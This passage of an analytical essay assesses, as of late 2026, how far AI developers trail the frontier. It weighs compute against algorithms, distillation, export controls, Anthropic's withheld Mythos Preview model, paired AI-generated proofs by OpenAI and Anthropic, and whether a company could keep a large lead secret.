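Competition among the leaders makes the problem worse. Zhipu gave up on distilling Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the safeguards, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff judged less protected. Distillers also pay for what they use. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has turned away a meaningful amount of revenue, on trillions of tokens. A rival that doesn't turn distillers away can keep that revenue, and trailing labs can keep learning from its model.

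## Whether chips buy a place at the frontier

A company that can afford enough chips has less need to copy anyone. xAI and Meta both had the money. xAI came within about a month of the frontier in July 2025, but Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026.

Those figures compare each developer's best ECI score with a trend line for the frontier. The line rises about 15 points a year from April 2024, when the acceleration began according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A negative lag means a model scored above the line for its date.

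| Developer | Shortest lag (months) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
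| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A developer's lag grows between releases and then drops all at once, so Google and Anthropic each had their longest and shortest lags in the same month. Even OpenAI was almost six months behind the line just before it released o1. A long lag therefore doesn't prove that a developer has dropped out of the race.

Meta's case was worse than a long wait between releases. About ten of its 19.5 months had passed since it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but Llama 4 was already more than nine months behind when it came out. (The five months that the table gives Meta in July 2024 is about twice the ten-week lag between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, presumably because the two calculations used different versions of the scores.)

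### What xAI and Meta did with their chips

xAI relied on very large training runs. A run on the scale of Grok 4, its model of July 2025, takes roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so xAI seems to have spent more compute than its rivals needed for similar results. This brought it close to the frontier but never put it in front. In November 2026, none of Arena's top ten models came from xAI.

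Meta was close to the frontier in mid-2024, but Llama 4 failed despite Meta's supply of chips. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, in favor of a closed model. Meta then recruited heavily for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, a fresh start that a poorer company might not have been able to afford. By November 2026 it had one model in Arena's top ten. That list included no OpenAI models, so it is weak evidence that Meta had caught up on difficult work, but Meta was clearly competing again.

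DeepSeek and Alibaba had far fewer chips than Meta, yet both came closer to the frontier than Meta did at any time in the table. Having a lot of chips is clearly not enough to lead, but it might still be necessary. One way to find out is to compare many models trained with different amounts of compute.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether the leading developers have better private methods or simply use more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it learned from. Then they fitted this equation:

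log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), which is zero when the score is 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models score than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

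Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer effect explains about 14%, and nearly half is residual. But the frontier includes only a few models, and Mertens and colleagues analyzed it separately by comparing the best model of the first period with the best of the last. They made the same comparison for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

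| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest capable model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, scores rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute rose about 5,000-fold. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that it explains 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, and they summarize the share at the frontier as 80% to 90%. (Those percentages depend on where one starts counting compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The changes in the table do not have this problem.)

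Below the frontier, methods matter much more. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and private methods contributed about as much as shared ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, but that skill lets some developers make small models with far less compute than others.

Part of that skill may come from compute used to train other models. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among a developer's methods, and the equation leaves out the compute used to train them, so a model that learns from a larger one looks efficient. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the last model in the right-hand column, by cutting down a bigger model and retraining it.

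The results also do not show which leading developer has the best methods. The estimates put Microsoft at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers and DeepSeek at 2.3 times, but Microsoft's models were mostly small. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are so wide that each company's advantage over small developers could be zero.

### Kaplan's case for algorithms

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, came to almost the opposite conclusion about recent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement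 learning.

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that total includes reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, at least forty times as many, for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025.

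The word "most" leaves room for large exceptions. A commenter under backslashN's post pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, could still have used more than 10²⁶. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites an outside guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos. The disclosure shows that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind many good models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's best models used little compute.

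The loss data are better evidence for Kaplan's point. 机器之心 gives the following figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points with almost no improvement in the underlying model's predictions. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These gains still took compute, because reinforcement learning uses it, but a larger first stage of training cannot explain them.

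### How far the two accounts agree

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not record the compute that such models use while answering. This excluded the largest improvement in method of the period and made GPT-4.5 the final frontier model, although o1 was already stronger. They report that frontier progress depends less on scale when the reasoning models are included, though scale remains the biggest factor.

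The compute figures are another weak point. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for the large closed models. The GPT-4.5 estimate may be too high. The −1.3 for the individual model means GPT-4.5 got about 40 times less out of its compute than Llama 2 70B did, after allowing for the date and the developer. GPT-4.5 may have been that inefficient, but an inflated estimate would produce the same result. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the −1.3 would shrink to about −0.5. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the estimated figures, but doing so removes many of the models at the frontier.

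A supplementary result in their study is closer to Kaplan's account. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.80. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as a 50-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold in the main results. The rise in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would then account for about 1.7 of the 2.5-point improvement. The sample is small, and errors in the compute estimates would make compute look less useful than it is, but the claim that methods contributed little at the frontier still looks fragile.

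The two accounts also cover different years. Mertens and colleagues stop in March 2025, after a period in which the largest training runs grew enormously, while Kaplan's compute figures are for 2026. Scale may well have dominated the first period and algorithms the second. *My picture of the present in AI* falls between the two accounts and guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

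Neither account directly shows how much chips help one company beat another. If every developer adopts the same better algorithms, algorithms can explain nearly all progress over time while compute explains nearly all the differences between developers in any given month. Private algorithms would create differences that compute doesn't explain, but Mertens and colleagues could not measure them well for the leaders.

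### Chips for experiments

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. That can be true even if the run that produces a finished model is small, because researchers also need chips to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, including smaller Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu.

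A single training run now constrains developers very little. By a rough calculation, if a B300 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, then about 12,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Many followers can get that many chips, but they can't also run the hundreds of failed or inconclusive tests from which a leader learns what to put into the run.

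Compute and algorithms are hard to separate as causes of a lead, because a company with ten times the chips can test more ideas at a realistic scale and so find better algorithms. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip most of them, so the spread of research results helps developers with fewer chips more. But if a leader keeps its results secret, its rivals have to repeat its failed experiments.

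### How many chips each side has

The Center for Technology and Statecraft reportedly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each have computing power equal to about 1.8 million B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's total. The table compares those totals with some other estimates in the same unit.

| | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.8 million |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million |
| All of China, expected purchases and production in 2026 | 320,000 |
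| The data center that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas | more than 300,000 |
| ByteDance's largest rented cluster, expected by summer 2026 | 250,000 |
| One training run on the scale of Grok 4 | about 50,000 |
| DeepSeek | less than 50,000 |

The estimate for China is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. It covers only one year's new chips and leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including the Oracle-owned cluster that ByteDance rents in Southeast Asia would raise the estimate by more than three-quarters. Some Chinese developers are therefore shorter of chips than others. ByteDance has access to at least five times as many as DeepSeek, which may help explain how ByteDance could reportedly do without distillation.

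Estimates of national compute agree fairly well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including rented capacity, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip), or roughly an eighth of the world's total. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and a lead of six to nine months.

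A sevenfold advantage in chips has produced a lead of well under a year. Chips evidently help, but diffusion and Chinese research have made up for most of the difference.

### How developers with few chips keep up

Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. A developer can invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

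A shortage of chips pushes researchers toward efficiency, which Chan describes as much more central to Chinese research than to American research, largely out of necessity. A company with small training runs can also more easily risk an untested design, because it loses less if the design fails. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important methods, including modern language models and reasoning models. Faster invention is therefore the least promising way for a poorer company to keep up, although it is the only one of the three ways that could put such a company ahead.

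Copying methods is easier and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train; o1's figure is very uncertain but may be ten times that. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept working. Leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their models.

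Distillation is the route that most favors followers, since a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. Epoch AI's evidence for its effect on training costs is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation along with other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

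The main estimate from the 809 models is that a tenfold disadvantage in training compute lowers a score of 80% to about 65%. If distillation reduces the disadvantage to threefold, the score falls only to 73%. Most customers could accept that score, but the follower would still be behind the leader.

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier. It attributed the fairly steady Chinese lag to a fairly steady compute gap, though it acknowledged that it lacked good data on companies' total compute. The link between compute and capability is loose even in Epoch's own examples, where the American and Chinese models that used the most training compute were not always the best.

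### Whether small budgets catch up by themselves

Diminishing returns might eventually make the leaders' extra chips worthless. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson made this case in 2025 and called it the "meek models" argument, because models with small budgets would inherit the earth. (Thompson is also one of the three researchers who compared the 809 models.)

The argument starts from a regularity in how models learn. As compute grows, a model's prediction error falls toward a floor that no model can go below:

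error = floor + k × compute^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so each removes less than the one before. All developers approach the same minimum error, so the leader's advantage must eventually shrink toward zero, even if its compute grows faster than its rivals'.

A simple simulation with invented numbers shows how slowly this can happen. Two developers start level, each with an avoidable error of 1. The leader triples its compute every year, the follower doubles its own, and b is 0.15.

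| Year | Leader's compute advantage | Leader's avoidable error | Follower's avoidable error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 26 times | 0.268 | 0.435 | 0.168 |
| 20 | 3,300 times | 0.037 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| 30 | 190,000 times | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |

The follower eventually catches up, but it first falls further behind for nearly eight years. If algorithmic progress were faster for both the leader and the follower, the same pattern would play out sooner.

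The argument also depends on small differences in prediction error meaning small differences in what models can do, and the evidence for that is poor. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.237, but the capability score in 机器之心's figures rose by 9.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from reinforcement learning. In the equation from the 809 models, a leader with ten times the follower's compute stays 0.79 log-odds ahead however large both budgets become. With that advantage, the leader scores 69% on a hard test where the follower scores 50%, but only 98% on an easy test where the follower scores 95%. The developers therefore seem to converge on the easy test, and the gap reappears on a harder one, much as it did with the new Artificial Analysis index in October.

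Some better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. A follower with smaller training runs would then gain less from the design than the leader, even if it copied it perfectly.

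The size of this effect depends on how far apart the developers are. In Davidson's example, the benefit grows 3.6-fold over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute raises the benefit by the same factor, that factor is about 1.3, so the design turns a leader's tenfold advantage into a 13-fold one. One such design changes little, but several in succession could noticeably widen the gap. There is faint evidence of the same effect in the 809 models. Shared progress was worth as much as a roughly 50-fold increase in compute for the larger models from major developers, but less than a twofold increase for the smaller ones.

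The meek models argument is more convincing for any fixed task. Once a model can do a job almost perfectly, extra compute can barely improve it, and cheaper models will later do the job as well. This doesn't mean followers will reach the frontier, because the frontier keeps moving to tasks on which models still fail.

### What export controls can change

The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to China so that the United States keeps its advantage in compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have only a short time to use AI infrastructure to pull ahead.

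China can't yet replace the restricted chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. How far China falls behind therefore depends heavily on which foreign chips it can get.

Slightly older chips are a good substitute for the newest ones in training. The think tank IFP calculated that with chips from Nvidia's previous generation, such as the H200, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. In the forecast of 320,000 B300-equivalents for 2026, legally imported H200s make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's chips about 25%. The B30A, a newer chip that Nvidia proposed to sell in China, would remove the extra cost. It was to deliver half the performance of a B300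 at half the price, according to IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), so a developer could match a B300 by buying two.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, that is about a million H100s. *No Red Flags* also describes new American restrictions in late 2026 and others still to come. The restrictions from late 2026 came too recently to explain why Chinese models fell further behind in November.

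In Gan's equation, a shortage of chips slows a follower's own research and can also slow diffusion, since reproducing a method takes experiments and a training run. The effect on research is limited, because the lag in the invented starting case cannot settle above 8 months even if the follower's own research stops. If the shortage also slowed diffusion by a quarter, that ceiling would rise to 10.7 months.

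Export controls should therefore lengthen China's lag mainly if they leave its developers with too few chips to use what they learn. Today's controls probably don't leave a company such as ByteDance that short of chips, and going by Kaplan's figures, a capable model seems to need fewer chips than policymakers assumed. California's and New York's AI safety laws both use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for frontier models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Controls could have more effect if leaders use a large stock of chips to speed up automated research, because a follower would then need many more chips than a single training run requires.

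## How close OpenAI and Anthropic are to each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar numbers of chips, and in November 2026 their best public models were about level too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

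Five points is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. OpenAI can't have made that much progress in eight days, so it must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something very close to it, when Fable 5.2 came out. The scores of 10 November compared Anthropic's newest model with one that OpenAI was about to replace, so they weren't good evidence that Anthropic was pulling away.

The tie is also inexact, because the ECI's margin of error means that two models with the same score may be a couple of months apart. The scores cover only models that outsiders can test, whereas a runaway lead would probably begin with models that a company keeps for its own staff. In 2026, outsiders learned a little about such models from one that Anthropic announced but withheld, and from mathematical proofs that both companies published.

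### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale because it was unusually good at attacking software. Only a few major technology companies got access, through Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing for policymakers from the think tank IAPS. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February. On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class three and a half months before ordinary customers did.

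If we compare what each company had internally, Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI was at most about two months of progress, not three and a half. On 24 February the best model on sale was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, about five ECI points below Mythos Preview's score of roughly 161. But nine days later OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which was only about 2.5 points below Mythos Preview. OpenAI presumably already had that model in February. Anthropic's lead was smaller still if OpenAI had something even better that it wasn't ready to release.

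The lead was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from the same spring, was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5).

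The April version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on harder hacking tests. In one, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it once. Some observers had thought the two models were equally good at hacking, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the April version and GPT-5.5.

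Mythos Preview's advantage is much less certain in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also looking much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A withheld model can evidently be far ahead in one skill and barely ahead in a closely related one, so a spectacular result in one field is poor evidence of a large general lead.

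Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. That was true for most researchers, but the British government's AI Security Institute did test it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model better at cyberattacks than earlier frontier models, especially attacks that take many steps. Outside testing can reveal a lot about an announced model, but not whether the company has others it hasn't mentioned.

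### How long OpenAI took to match it

If OpenAI had stayed three months ahead of the cybersecurity trend, as it was with GPT-5.5, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early August. Later events fit this estimate. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been holding models back, and that OpenAI had said it was pausing development of such models while it dealt with safety problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra was out, and its ECI score was well above Mythos Preview's. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI models already had superhuman ability to break into computer systems (Fortune, 2026).

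OpenAI therefore probably took four or five months to match Mythos Preview at exploiting software. Epoch AI's estimates are so uncertain that the true gap could be anything from almost no time to most of a year.

OpenAI could follow fairly quickly, perhaps partly because Anthropic's advance depended on model size. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. If so, a rival with as many chips could do the same without learning any of Anthropic's secrets.

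Developers with far fewer chips weren't very far behind either. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with closed models from between mid-March and mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the middle of that period. A model that anyone can download may therefore be close to the ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell in April. But if GLM-5.3 only matches the models from just before Mythos Preview, it is still well short of that ability.

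### Two pairs of proofs

Twice in the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each used an internal model to obtain the same major result in theoretical computer science and published it on the same day.

In the October result, both companies' models found a method for solving a puzzle called 3-SAT in fewer steps than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying every one. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

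In November the models proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but Valiant conjectured that no similarly quick sequence of additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

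| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential Time Hypothesis** | | |
| Date found | 16 October | 16 October |
| Date announced | 26 October | 26 October |
| Steps needed, according to the paper | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) | the same |
| **VP ≠ VNP** | | |
| Time posted (Beijing, 24 November) | 05:43 | 09:30 |
| Steps needed for the permanent | at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |
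| Length of the computer-checked proof | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |

The dates for the October discovery are fairly well supported. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its method on the same day. It also cites an account in the journal *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it, which matches the gap between 16 October and OpenAI's announcement of the result on 26 October.

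The best evidence of how close the two companies were on VP ≠ VNP is when they posted their proofs. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), OpenAI posted its paper 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. OpenAI's paper came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. To write them after seeing Anthropic's paper, OpenAI's models would have had to produce more than 1,900 lines a minute, in addition to finding the proof. OpenAI very probably had its proof already and released it then because Anthropic had gone first.

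### Whether the pairs mean equal ability

The simplest explanation of the pairs is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are about equally good at mathematics. Several other factors could explain some of the coincidence.

Publication dates are the easiest part of the evidence to discount, because a company that knows its rival is about to announce a result has good reason to hurry out its own. Competition had already affected timing in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AInauten's *OpenAI’s sly mathematical breakthrough sends a chill through academia* describes that work as a last-minute sprint against a competing team. OpenAI may have finished its VP ≠ VNP proof days before or days after Anthropic finished its own.

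A company may also have heard that a result exists. Such a hint helps most when the answer is surprising. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or something stronger, so most researchers would not have spent much effort trying to refute it. A company that learned a rival had refuted it would know which direction to search in. The answer to Valiant's question surprised few experts, so a hint there would have shown only that current models could find a proof.

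But if both models really refuted the hypothesis on 16 October, a hint would have had to pass between the companies within hours, or while the work was still going on. That seems unlikely, so the October pair is stronger evidence of similar ability than the November pair.

We can't tell from the proofs whether either company copied. The October papers give exactly the same number of steps, which looks suspicious. However, Novaknown points out that the method in OpenAI's computer-checked version is slightly slower than the one in its 25 October paper, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI may therefore have improved its result shortly before publishing, and we don't know whether it had heard about Anthropic's by then.

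Anthropic's result in the November papers is stronger than OpenAI's, but the methods have something in common. Aaronson (2026), a leading complexity theorist, wrote in the blog post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his first impression was that the techniques look similar. Both proofs shorten a calculation in a highly nontrivial way and then use diagonalization, a classic method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that some ideas match while some key steps differ. Two teams working from the same published mathematics could easily produce that mixture without any contact.

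There is a precedent from July, when two groups of researchers proved the same result in cryptography. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that an MIT doctoral student and two cryptographers from the University of California had both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. The shared model makes the coincidence less surprising. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models are different, but the companies train them on much of the same literature and with broadly similar methods, so the same problems may tend to be easy for both.

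The pairs are also selected from a longer list of results. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented two other discoveries, in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory, alongside the refutation. As far as is known, Anthropic had matched only the refutation. In November, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis shortly before VP ≠ VNP, and Aaronson mentions no OpenAI counterpart. Someone could argue from these unmatched results alone that either company was ahead, but the results may just reflect which problems each company chose to work on.

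Even so, a very large lead is hard to reconcile with the October dates. Fourteen million tokens is about as much text as a hundred novels, which is a small job for a company with more than a million chips. If either company had been half a year ahead of the other, it could probably have refuted the hypothesis in the spring, unless it never asked its models to try. A lead of a few weeks, or even two months, would be easy to miss, because the date of a discovery depends partly on when somebody thought to ask the question.

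The proofs also demonstrate only mathematical ability. Computers can check mathematical work, so models can practice it on a huge scale. Two companies could be equal in mathematics but some way apart in a skill such as designing experiments, where answers are harder to grade.

### Google's position

Google belongs to the leading group but was behind OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026. Siegler wrote in August that some people had once worried Google was pulling away, but that it had since fallen behind again. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had narrowed the gap again.

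Argon is probably also the first Google model to match Mythos Preview's overall score. The ECI record was then about 169, so Argon only had to be within eight points of the leaders to do so. If it was, Google matched Mythos Preview about six months after Anthropic announced it. OpenAI took at most five months.

On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack, Epoch AI lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, dating from November 2025, so its age explains some of the difference.

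No Google model produced either of the paired proofs. That is weak evidence about Google's unreleased models, since Google may not have tried those two problems or may have been slower to publish.

Few other companies seem likely to join these three soon. According to Siegler, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, although their companies still have teams building their own models. Both companies can be relaxed about this because each has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

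### Whether a company could hide a large lead

More chips are unlikely to open a sudden gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If they started with equal compute and those rates continued, Anthropic would have about 1.8 times as much after two years. By the main estimate from the 809 models, that much extra training compute would raise a score of 50% to only about 55%. A large lead would more likely come from better methods, including those that AI systems discover, and a company could try to keep its methods secret.

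Big projects are hard to keep secret mainly because so many people know about them. Employees change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes go to the press. But a company whose AI systems could do most of its engineering might need only a few people to direct thousands of AI workers. These workers can't resign or talk to journalists on their own time. The company can read everything they write and erase their memory of a task afterward. An authoritarian state that wanted that much control over human researchers would have to lock them up and watch them constantly, which would be expensive and make them much less productive.

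The company could also limit what the remaining employees knew by dividing them into teams that each saw only part of the work, and it could have AI systems monitor their computers for attempts to leak. People might not believe an employee who did speak out, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. To convince the public, the employee would probably need copies of internal messages or of the models' research.

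A company might have good reasons to keep its lead secret. Rivals that knew about it might spend more to catch up. Its government might shut the project down or take it over, and foreign spies would try to steal the model. The company also wouldn't need to sell its best model if using it for internal research was worth more. It could support itself by selling weaker models, or by renting the best one to a few customers in a business such as quantitative trading, where a little extra intelligence earns a lot of money.

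Money is also the main practical objection to a company hiding its best work. According to Epoch AI, computing cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Investors will more readily give sums like that to a company whose products they can see improving, and so far they have put a lot of weight on growth in users and revenue. Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit good people, at least until the company no longer needed them.

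Outsiders might also notice the physical signs. Satellites can photograph data centers, and Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the leading developers use and archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings every day. If a company had far more chips than its customers could plausibly keep busy, or abruptly stopped hiring junior researchers, people would ask why. They might not get a clear answer, because chips that serve customers look the same from outside as chips running AI systems that do research, and outsiders don't know exactly how much computing a typical request takes. A burst of progress lasting only a few months could be over before they worked it out.

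AI workers may also be less secure than they seem. If models are already superhuman at breaking into computer systems, as Pachocki wrote, a rival government can use them to steal a company's secrets without persuading any employee to talk. The company can use the same models to find and fix its weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

Competition gives a company another reason to reveal what its models can do. If OpenAI had kept its VP ≠ VNP proof secret for another month, Anthropic would have gotten all the credit. A company that holds back a much better model also loses customers to whoever sells the next best one. The pressure to reveal training methods is much weaker, because a company can profit from a method while keeping it secret. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn what a hidden model can do than how the company built it, which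 a rival needs to know to catch up.

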